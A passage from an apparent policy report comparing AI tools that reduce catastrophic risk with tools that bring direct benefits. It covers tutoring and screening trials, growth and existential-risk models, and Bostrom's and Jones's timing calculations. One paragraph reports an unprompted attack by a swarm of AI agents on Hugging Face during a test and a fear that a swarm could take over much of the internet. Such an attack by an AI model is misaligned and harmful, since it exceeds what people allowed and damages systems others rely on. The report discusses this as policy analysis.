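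Other trials have had better and worse results. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Ghana in which pupils used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week and gained 0.36 standard deviations. They also cite a study in Türkiye in which AI harmed longer-term learning when pupils relied on it too heavily. Results there were better when the researchers added prompts designed to protect learning. This is the kind of correction the argument refers to, in which a trial reveals a harm and a change in design reduces it. In December 2025, De Simone and colleagues released a package that lets others reproduce their analysis.

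Nobody can test protection against rare catastrophes in this way. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is 1% a year and a new tool halves it. The chance of avoiding one for fifty years is about 61% without the tool and 78% with it, so after fifty years without a catastrophe, people would still have very little idea whether the tool had worked. Fire departments can compare thousands of buildings to learn which smoke alarms save lives, but researchers can't make a similar comparison for global catastrophes because they have only one world to observe.

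Developers of risk-reducing tools can still run partial tests, such as sending fake orders for dangerous DNA to a screening system and counting how many it catches. MASAI's main outcome was also an indirect measure, interval cancers rather than deaths. But researchers know that interval cancers are deadlier than those found at screening, as the trade site Femtech Insider notes. Nobody has comparable evidence on how many pandemics a DNA-screening system prevents.

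Being able to measure a health tool's benefits is a good reason to trust estimates of them and to expect the tool to improve, but a weaker reason to think they are larger than the benefits of reducing catastrophic risk. A funder who backs only what trials can measure will neglect rare disasters, however much harm they would do.

### Who waits longest

Delays tend to hurt people with the fewest alternatives. A rich family whose child falls behind can hire a tutor right away. De Simone and colleagues report that about 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a text suited to their age, and that most school systems can't afford individual tutoring. Without an AI tutor, many of these children would have no tutor.

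Building a tool doesn't ensure that it reaches poor pupils. The World Bank team chose schools that had computer labs, and even there the power and internet often failed. Pupils at every level benefited, but those with better grades and those from better-off homes gained more. (Girls also gained more than boys, which made up for their lower starting scores.) A programme like this could help poor pupils and still widen the gap between them and richer ones.

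Amodei makes a similar distinction between inventing a treatment and distributing it. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, and says this would take a huge effort. He is less confident about economic growth, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix than a technical problem.

The length of that lag can matter more than the date of the invention. Suppose that, of the 50,000 people a year our treatment could save, 40,000 live in countries that get it ten years late. Inventing it a year sooner saves 50,000 lives, while cutting the lag to seven years saves 120,000. Someone who favours direct benefits because they help the poorest should therefore often fund delivery before invention, including electricity, clinics and teacher training.

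### Whether the market would supply the tools anyway

Amodei's 2024 essay also contains a clear argument against this position. He explains that he usually talks about risks because market forces will bring many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. On that view, extra money for a health tool mostly pays for work a company would soon have done without it.

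Breast screening partly supports his view. The company ScreenPoint Medical developed and sold the program used in MASAI. Health systems can buy it to save radiologists' time, which is scarce, and several Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. A charity that built a rival program would probably add little. But the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government paid for the research that showed the method was safe. A company has reason to run trials that help it sell its product, but less reason to publish disappointing results or test the product against a competitor's.

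In Nigeria, the chatbot was already free on the market. The World Bank, with money from the Mastercard Foundation, paid to turn it into a tutoring programme, including lesson guides and teacher training. Amodei points out that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without charity, so markets can reach poor people with cheap products they want. But schools with little money and unreliable electricity are much less attractive customers.

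The largest gap may be in data. In September 2026, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. If a company publishes its data, its competitors benefit without paying, and if it keeps the data secret, most of the possible benefit is lost.

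Three of the grants show where this happens:

- OpenADMET will create open data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs. Mahajan and Trefethen say that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because this is hard to predict.
- CTD Commons will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed drugs and publish them. These files record what went wrong, but companies usually keep them private.
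- The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells, and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them, to help researchers design personal cancer vaccines.

The best evidence for the foundation's claim is AlphaFold2, which predates the programme. This AI system, which transformed the prediction of protein structures, learned from a public collection, the Protein Data Bank, and succeeded in an open competition. The company that built it didn't have to pay for decades of laboratory work first. Amodei's essay supports the same point by listing a shortage of data among the things that extra intelligence can't fix.

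The new grants have no results yet. It isn't clear whether companies will give CTD Commons their files, and even an excellent dataset may not lead to a treatment. Still, the two claims about markets are fairly consistent. Companies will build and improve a finished product if hospitals in rich countries want to buy it, but they are much less likely to pay for shared data, independent trials or delivery to people with little money. The argument that health tools are not neglected is therefore a reason not to fund another screening program, but it doesn't apply to the data or the trial.

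### How likely the catastrophe is

Some people put direct benefits first because they think others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. If the risks are smaller, speeding up defences achieves much less. In the earlier example with uncertain dates, speeding up a defence by four months cut the expected risk by about 1.7 percentage points, assuming a 10% chance of catastrophe if the danger arrived first. If that chance is 0.1%, the same speed-up cuts the risk by only 0.017 points.

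Amodei takes the catastrophic risks of AI seriously, but he also gives sceptics some of their better arguments. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he set out five kinds of danger, including AI systems that act against human wishes, terrorists who use AI to cause mass destruction, and dictators who use it to seize power. But he rejected the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He argued that people who make this claim mistake a loose theoretical argument for a proof and assume that an AI system pursues one narrow goal, which present models do not do. He also accepted that AI might advance more slowly than he expected, or that some or all of the dangers might never materialise. Because regulation can destroy economic value, he wanted limited rules at first and stronger ones only if the evidence of danger grew.

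By September he thought it had. *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and Amodei gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he would now accept more delay to get there safely.

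The July attack makes it much harder to argue that AI agents will simply do as they are told. It is weaker evidence of a risk of global catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, but sceptics can still dispute this judgement about future systems.

However, scepticism about AI risk is a limited argument for putting direct benefits first. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control may still worry about pandemics, and so have good reason to fund tools that detect them. And if the reason for doubt is that AI will progress slowly, the medical advances Amodei hopes for also become less likely. The case for direct benefits is strongest if AI progresses quickly and poses little danger, which sceptics would have to argue for separately.

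People who accept the danger disagree about how much delay it justifies. In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that companies should slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the waiting times involved. Eli Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The table applies these delays to the treatment that saves 50,000 people a year, pessimistically assuming that the treatment is delayed by the full amount. The ten-year figure is only an illustration of "many years".

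| Delay | Proposal | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones | 1,900 |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's minimum delay to training its next model | 5,800 |
| 60 to 90 days | The waiting period Amodei wants in law | 8,200 to 12,300 |
| 1 to 2 years | The extra time Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 10 years | An illustration of Lifland's "many years" | 500,000 |

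These figures cover a single treatment, so a delay would harm patients far more if AI were about to produce hundreds of treatments. But the shortest delay may do them almost no harm. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a promise of a 14-day delay, which he considers hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure. The promise covers only research aimed at making future AI systems more capable, so medical researchers could use the new model during those two weeks.

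## The case that the two goals mostly coincide

People who think the goals mostly coincide make two separate claims. The first is that many protective technologies also improve ordinary life, so a funder can often serve both goals with the same tool. The second is that prosperity makes societies safer, so a tool that makes people richer also reduces risk, even if it has no direct protective use. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, air filters would still prevent colds even if economic growth raised the risk of catastrophe.

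### Protection that people use every day

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave the best-known version of the claim about tools in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who had few reservations about speeding up technological progress. Buterin agreed that delay does great harm. Both world wars are visible on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He also thought that the direction of progress matters, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead to the right one. He argued that the ozone layer is recovering and solar power is cheap because people deliberately worked on those problems.

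Buterin called his alternative "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't concentrate power in a small elite. In *d/acc* (2025), he restated the idea, listed four kinds of defence (physical, biological, cyber and information), and added that tools that help people "survive" are closely related to those that help them "thrive".

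Equipment that cleans indoor air, for example, serves both goals. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out partly because most buildings already filter and ventilate their air. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and filters halve that number to 1.5, the outbreak still grows. If masks and staying at home then cut it by another 40%, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the same precautions would only have cut it to 1.8. Between pandemics, the filters keep removing smoke and ordinary viruses, so a school has a reason to install them whatever it thinks about pandemic risk.

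Secure software also serves both goals. A flaw that lets a hostile state shut down a power grid may also let a criminal hold a hospital's records to ransom, so fixing it helps people even if no war comes. Buterin's examples of physical defence include solar panels and batteries, which provide clean power and can keep a town running when it loses its connection to the grid. His examples of information defence include prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Weather forecasting both helps farmers plan and warns cities about hurricanes.

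Some of Buterin's other links are much weaker. He suggests that research on viruses that stay in the body after COVID-19 might explain Alzheimer's disease and even be key to ending ageing, but that depends on several things nobody has shown. A list of tools with two benefits also can't show how common such tools are. Among the four examples from the start of this report, the forecasting system and the protein-design model could serve both goals. The cancer-screening model does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and the treaty-verification tool does little for anyone's health or income unless it prevents one.

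People also disagree about which technologies are protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) accepts flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft as clear cases. But a missile shield could make a country more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation, and an army with a vaccine could release a disease that its enemies can't resist. Clean air is less open to this objection than most defences because air filters are hard to use in an attack.

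Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, support similar measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), although they are much more sceptical about AI catastrophe. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Since nobody knows which harms will appear, they want governments to invest in resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They prefer this to restricting access to powerful AI, because restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies. They would also rely more on defences such as email filters, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster.

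Resilience is attractive because it helps under many forecasts. Better computer security, for example, is useful whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. But resilience can't repair an existential disaster, which by definition allows no recovery. It can only stop a smaller disaster from growing into one, and that takes time.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from some AI safety researchers, who told him that his defences would take too long if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three. He answered that he would first consider making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. A cut that deep would also delay cancer models and AI tutors, so reducing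 risk would conflict with improving welfare on the short timeline that worries people most.

### Whether prosperity makes societies safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a mathematical version of the claim about prosperity in *Existential Risk and Growth*, where they study how faster technological progress would affect the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe. Their main quantity is the hazard rate, the probability of a catastrophe per year if none has happened yet. If X is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time, the probability of survival is e^(−X). Unless the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, the area grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

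Halting technological progress can therefore be dangerous. A society that stopped advancing while its hazard rate was 0.1% a year would have about a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, and a lower chance of surviving longer. If each level of technology has its own hazard rate, a society that advances faster spends less time at the dangerous levels.

That only helps if the later levels are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect them to be, because richer societies will give up more for safety. *Securing Posterity*, Aschenbrenner's plain-language account in Works in Progress, notes that people today sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than people did a hundred years ago, because they are richer and value life more. An additional dollar also matters less to someone who already has plenty. Under the assumptions in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, doubling a person's consumption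 makes an additional dollar worth about 65% less to them.

In their model, the level of technology, A, determines how much a society could consume. The society consumes a share x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning a dangerous production method or by paying for pandemic detection. In the simulation, the hazard rate is proportional to A × x². Suppose technology doubles:

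- If the society gives up nothing, its consumption doubles and so does the hazard rate.
- If it gives up 30%, the hazard rate stays about the same and people still consume 40% more than before.
- If it gives up half, people consume the same as before and the hazard rate halves.

In this model, a poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because it values more food and housing above a small reduction in risk. Its hazard rate therefore rises as technology advances. Once it is rich enough, it starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

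Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049 and then declines. In the model, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that by about 0.7 percentage points. The dates aren't forecasts, since the authors chose some of the settings to match an often-cited estimate of today's risk and others to make the curve easy to see.

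### When faster growth raises the risk

The result depends on how people value additional wealth. If a 1% rise in consumption is worth at least as much to a rich society as to a poor one, society never spends enough on safety, so a catastrophe is eventually certain, and faster growth can bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that the rise is worth less to the rich, in which case survival is possible. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might still be unavoidable if larger economies were much more dangerous and research quickly became less productive.

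It also matters whether the danger comes from having a dangerous technology or from developing a new one. The first kind, state risk, builds up every year, as with a stock of nuclear weapons. The second kind is transition risk, as when physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The table shows made-up examples of a society advancing at its normal speed or twice as fast.

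| Source of danger | Total risk at normal speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year during a dangerous stage that normally lasts 50 years | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Five inventions that each carry a 1% risk at any speed | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Five inventions that each carry a 1% risk, or 2% if people rush | 4.9% | 9.6% |

If the danger comes from a few reckless experiments, going faster doesn't help and may make things worse. Never running the experiments would be safer still, though society would lose any benefits they might have brought.

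Faster growth can also fail to reduce risk if protective technology doesn't keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed timetable while all other technology speeds up. With a large enough speed-up, the chance of survival drops to zero. People who want risk-reducing tools first have this possibility in mind.

AI may be a case of this kind. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. If the company just slows down, it runs each risky model for longer and the next model is no safer to build. In one version, the company instead starts by putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path with more computing power left over for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75%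 to 8%, but customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five. Gan's numbers are based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they only illustrate how a delay could reduce risk if people used it to learn something that protects them later.

The most doubtful assumption is that governments will buy the right amount of safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who weighs each loss of consumption against the reduction in risk. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh examined why real governments and markets are likely to spend too little. Much of the benefit of safety spending goes to people in other countries or people who aren't born yet.

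In a forum discussion of the 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Greater wealth can let a country in an arms race afford a more dangerous one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AI with general human abilities. If each company has more resources, the AI is likely to arrive sooner, but the risk of doom may rise or fall, depending on the size of the market.

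The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection in his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, he argued that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model made consumption the source of risk, when the worst dangers probably come from technology. The 2024 model mostly avoids this problem because its hazard rate rises with technology. But it still depends on safety spending working well enough against the dangers of future technology, which nobody can check in advance.

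In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high", but not that faster is always safer. The safest rate can be finite if each additional simultaneous experiment adds more danger than the last, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary. 2PM itself goes further and claims that a pause merely prolongs exposure to danger. That may be true of a permanent halt to all technology, but it doesn't follow for a one-year pause on the most powerful AI while work on vaccines, computer security and everything else continues.

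### Broad and targeted efforts

Even if prosperity reduces risk, there may be much better ways to reduce it. In a 2013 talk, the philosopher Nick Beckstead contrasted broad and targeted ways to shape the far future. Broad efforts, such as improving education, make people better able to deal with whatever comes, while targeted efforts address a particular scenario, such as an asteroid heading for Earth.

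Broad efforts don't require anyone to predict the danger, but they tend to strengthen everyone, including the people who create the next risk. In 1900, no funder could have planned a project to prevent nuclear war, but better schools would have helped the people who later had to prevent one. The same schools would also have helped train the physicists who built the bomb.

The other weakness is the number of steps between improving welfare and reducing risk. In an example from Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, better crops might lead to less hunger, fewer wars and lower existential risk. Suppose an AI tool for farmers reduces hunger by 5%, hunger causes 10% of the risk of a major war, and such wars account for 20% of existential risk. The tool then removes 0.1% of existential risk (5% × 10% × 20%). A targeted tool that removed 1% would reduce risk ten times as much. The farming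 tool may still be the better project because it feeds people, but its effect on risk adds very little to the case for it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They recommend well-targeted risk-reduction measures that do little to slow general progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a similar lesson from an older model by the economist Charles Jones, in which growth isn't bad but is less valuable than safety, and the two compete for the same inventors. A funder who believed all of this would still have a reason to rank the tools.

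### Why one tool is rarely the best for both goals

The main objection to this position comes from Gregory Lewis's 2016 essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. Lewis imagines a man who believes giving money to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When someone tells him she cares more about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. This could be true, but it would be an odd coincidence. More likely, he had already decided to support the opera and looked for reasons afterwards.

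Even if the two goals are related, a claim that the same tool is best for both is suspicious. Suppose people score many possible tools on reducing risk and improving welfare. The scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A tool that scores two standard deviations above average for reducing risk (roughly the top 2%) is then expected to score only one above average for welfare. It has about a 12% chance of scoring at least two above average for welfare. That is about five times the chance for a random tool, so the goals do overlap, but the best tool for one is still unlikely to be the best for the other.

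Buterin's list warrants some of this suspicion. He made his name in cryptography and blockchains, and several of the technologies he recommends for protecting the world, including prediction markets and cryptographic privacy tools, were already popular in that field. He may still be right about them, but a funder should probably ask for evidence from somebody who didn't already like the technology.

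The same test applies to people on the other side. A researcher who builds forecasting tools to reduce existential risk might tell a health ministry that the tools are also the best way to help the sick. The ministry should compare them with vaccines and clinics before accepting that claim.

### When a joint choice can still win

A funder with both goals can add each tool's two scores and pick one with a very high total, even if it isn't the best for either goal. The table compares the options, assuming that the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 and that half the money buys half the benefit. The tool chosen for both goals is two standard deviations above average on the combined score, so it is as rare on that score as each specialised tool is on the score for its own goal.

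| How the funder spends the money | Risk reduction score | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| All on a top tool for risk | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| All on a top tool for welfare | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Half on each of those tools | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All on a top tool for the combined score | 1.7 | 1.7 |

As Lewis would expect, each specialised tool does better on its own goal than the joint choice does. But the joint choice does better on both goals than splitting the money between the specialised tools.

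A tool with everyday uses also has practical advantages that these scores may not reflect. Tools that protect only against rare disasters often have few customers, and it is hard to tell whether they work. People run an air filter every day, so they pay for its upkeep, notice when it breaks, and already have it in the building when a pandemic starts. Tools that serve both goals can also attract more supporters. Forethought expects nearly everyone, whatever their priorities, to welcome faster progress on beneficial applications, whereas attempts to slow a technology down create opponents.

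A joint choice can lose its advantage if a few tools are far better than the rest. Suppose the best tool for risk scores 100 on risk and 1 on welfare, the best tool for welfare scores the reverse, and the best joint tool scores 30 on each. Splitting the money evenly between the two specialised tools gives about 50 on each goal, well above the joint tool's 30. Researchers have found similar gaps between the best health programmes and typical ones, so a funder shouldn't assume the scores follow a bell curve.

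The table also gives both goals the same weight. If a funder values one standard deviation of risk reduction ten times as much as one of welfare, its best choice in the bell-curve example scores about 2.0 on risk and 1.1 on welfare, almost the same scores as the specialised tool for risk.

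## How much welfare a reduction in risk is worth

A funder choosing between a tool that reduces risk and one with direct benefits needs a common scale, and the simplest is the number of lives saved.

Suppose the funder can afford only one of two projects. Project A cuts the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. Project B is almost sure to work, and it brings forward by one year the treatment from the earlier example, which saves 50,000 people a year. About 8 billion people are alive, so A saves 80,000 lives in expectation (8 billion ÷ 100,000), 30,000 more than B. The projects would be equally good if A cut the chance of extinction by 6.25 in a million (50,000 ÷ 8 billion).

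If the estimate of how much A cuts the risk is ten times too high, the ranking reverses. A cut of 1 in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which makes B about six times better. Mistakes of that size are easy to make, because the estimate for A is usually several guesses multiplied together. In the earlier example where the dates were uncertain by five years either way, speeding up a defence by four months had a 1 in 30 chance of getting it in place before the danger. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of extinction if the danger comes first, and a 1 in 5 chance that people adopt the defence and it works. A then cuts the risk by 1 in 150,000 and saves about 53,000 lives in expectation, slightly more than B. If the chance of successful adoption is 1 in 10, A saves about 27,000, fewer than B.

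A funder who is unsure how much A would cut the risk should average the possibilities, but the average can depend almost entirely on the most optimistic one. If the cut is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, A saves about 404,000 lives in expectation, and 400,000 of them come from the first possibility. Tools can also raise the risk. If A has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, compared with 80,000 if the cut were certain.

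The comparison also depends on how many years of life each project saves per person. In an extinction, the average person would lose roughly 40 years. If B's patients are elderly and gain 15 years each, the break-even cut in risk falls to 2.3 in a million. If they are small children who gain 65, it rises to about 10 in a million, which is almost exactly what A achieves. A compares well with B partly because extinction would kill everyone. A tool to prevent a pandemic that would kill 100 million people would have to cut the risk by 1 in 2,000 to match B.

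### Counting people who don't exist yet

All these figures leave out future generations. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered what happens if they count as much as people alive today. He estimated that each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10 billion people. With 10^13 stars, that makes 10^23 people, so each second of delay in settling the region loses more than ten trillion potential lives. (If computers could run human minds, he put the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.)

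This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically affect the date of settlement by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the total. A one-percentage-point cut in existential risk gains one part in 100, which is worth a delay of 10 million years. He concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should minimise existential risk before doing anything else. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never settling space at all, as the forum entry *Astronomical waste* points out.)

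Bostrom's ratio depends on distant welfare counting about as much as present welfare. He thought his conclusion would still hold with some discounting, but an ordinary discount rate greatly reduces the ratio. If people value welfare 1% less for each year of waiting, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the total value, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay.

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but he objects that a future with high risk is probably short. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it will last five centuries on average, counting this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, which is worth a tenth of a century (2% × 5). If the risk is 1% a century, removing a tenth of it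 raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, but humanity lasts 100 centuries on average if it survives this one, so the gain is the same. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life at any constant level of risk, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

The table applies this to projects A and B. The middle two rows assume 10 billion lives per century. The last row assumes that Bostrom's population of 10^23 people lasts for a billion years, with each person living for a century.

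| Who counts | Lives lost in an extinction | Lives saved by project A | Cut in risk needed to match project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8 billion | 80,000 | 6.25 in a million |
| Everyone, if the risk stays at 20% a century | 50 billion | 500,000 | 1 in a million |
| Everyone, if the risk stays at 1% a century | 1 trillion | 10 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Everyone, if humanity settles the supercluster | 10^30 | 10^25 | 1 in 2 × 10^25 |

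Someone who accepts the last row will choose A even if the estimate for A is wrong by a factor of a trillion. In the second row, a tenfold error is enough to make the projects tied.

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. If humanity gets through a dangerous period and the risk then falls close to zero, the expected future becomes very long again. Proposed reasons for such a fall include economic growth and settling other planets, but Thorstad doubts that these would lower the risk both far enough and soon enough. He has also pointed out that for humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century must be below about 1 in 2 million. Bostrom's percentage point is therefore much harder to gain than it sounds, because preventing one catastrophe this century doesn't keep the risk that low for ten million centuries.

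Large numbers of future people therefore strengthen the case for project A, but how much depends mostly on risks in later centuries, and hardly anyone has evidence about them.

### What governments already spend to save a life

Governments can leave this dispute aside and still find that they spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show this. They think the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would also require people today to accept extreme sacrifices for small cuts in existential risk. A democratic government couldn't adopt such a policy, but it can apply the tests it already uses for road safety and clean air to nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

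According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), United States agencies routinely value saving a life at about $10 million. There are about 340 million Americans, so project A would save 3,400 of them in expectation, a benefit of $34 billion. Even counting only Americans alive today, a $1 billion programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million.

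This test shows whether a project is worth its price, but not which project to fund first. If project B's patients were all Americans, its benefit would be $500 billion, compared with $34 billion for A. Counting only one country's citizens reduces the measured benefit of a global defence, but not that of a treatment for people at home. Shulman and Thornley's argument is a good reason to spend more on preventing catastrophes when the money would otherwise go to something less valuable. If the money could instead fund a cheap and effective health programme, the funder still has to compare the two.

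### When delay kills people alive today

Bostrom noted in 2003 that his conclusion changes if only existing people matter. Extinction would then be a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. He added that if technology could one day stop ageing, people alive now would have a strong reason to want that technology soon.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if they care only about those already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence under human control to cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

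Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, it would be 33%. Maximising expected years also ignores people's dislike of such gambles. He notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

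People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, existing people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after it, and safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate r. Rearranging his solution shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). Below that point, waiting another year loses more lives than it saves. The waiting times in the table come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

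| Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

A tool that automates safety research would help even someone who cares only about today's patients, because faster research would bring cures sooner. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 50% a year instead of 10%, the wait before launch is five and a half years shorter, and the risk at launch is about 3% instead of 19%. Health tools can also make people safer. Bostrom considers a treatment that reduces age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Most people could then expect to live another 50 years, so it might make sense to wait that long while researchers reduced the risk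 to almost nothing.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The 2.5% rate does give an average of 40 more years, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today will die several decades from now. If the formula uses 0.8% and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, launch should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, that means waiting roughly a decade instead of eight months.

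Bostrom also considers versions in which researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. In many of these, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

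In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper thought the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom himself warns at the start of the forum version that he left out other important factors that would affect the best date. It's fair to treat the paper as an answer to one narrow question, but that answer still matters here because it shows that caring about present people doesn't automatically favour health tools over safety tools.

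### Growth, longer lives and the risk people would accept

Most economists measure welfare partly by what people can consume, so their measures count higher incomes as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a simple economic model to ask how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth.

In his model, a society uses a powerful AI system for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The society chooses T to make e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible, where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consumption c and death counts as zero. It should keep going until

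v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c).

Here u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 a person, so v is now about 6. If growth g is 10% a year and the yearly risk δ is 1%, g/δ is 10. The society should therefore use the AI until the value of a year of life rises from about six years of consumption to ten.

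How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an additional dollar. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter.

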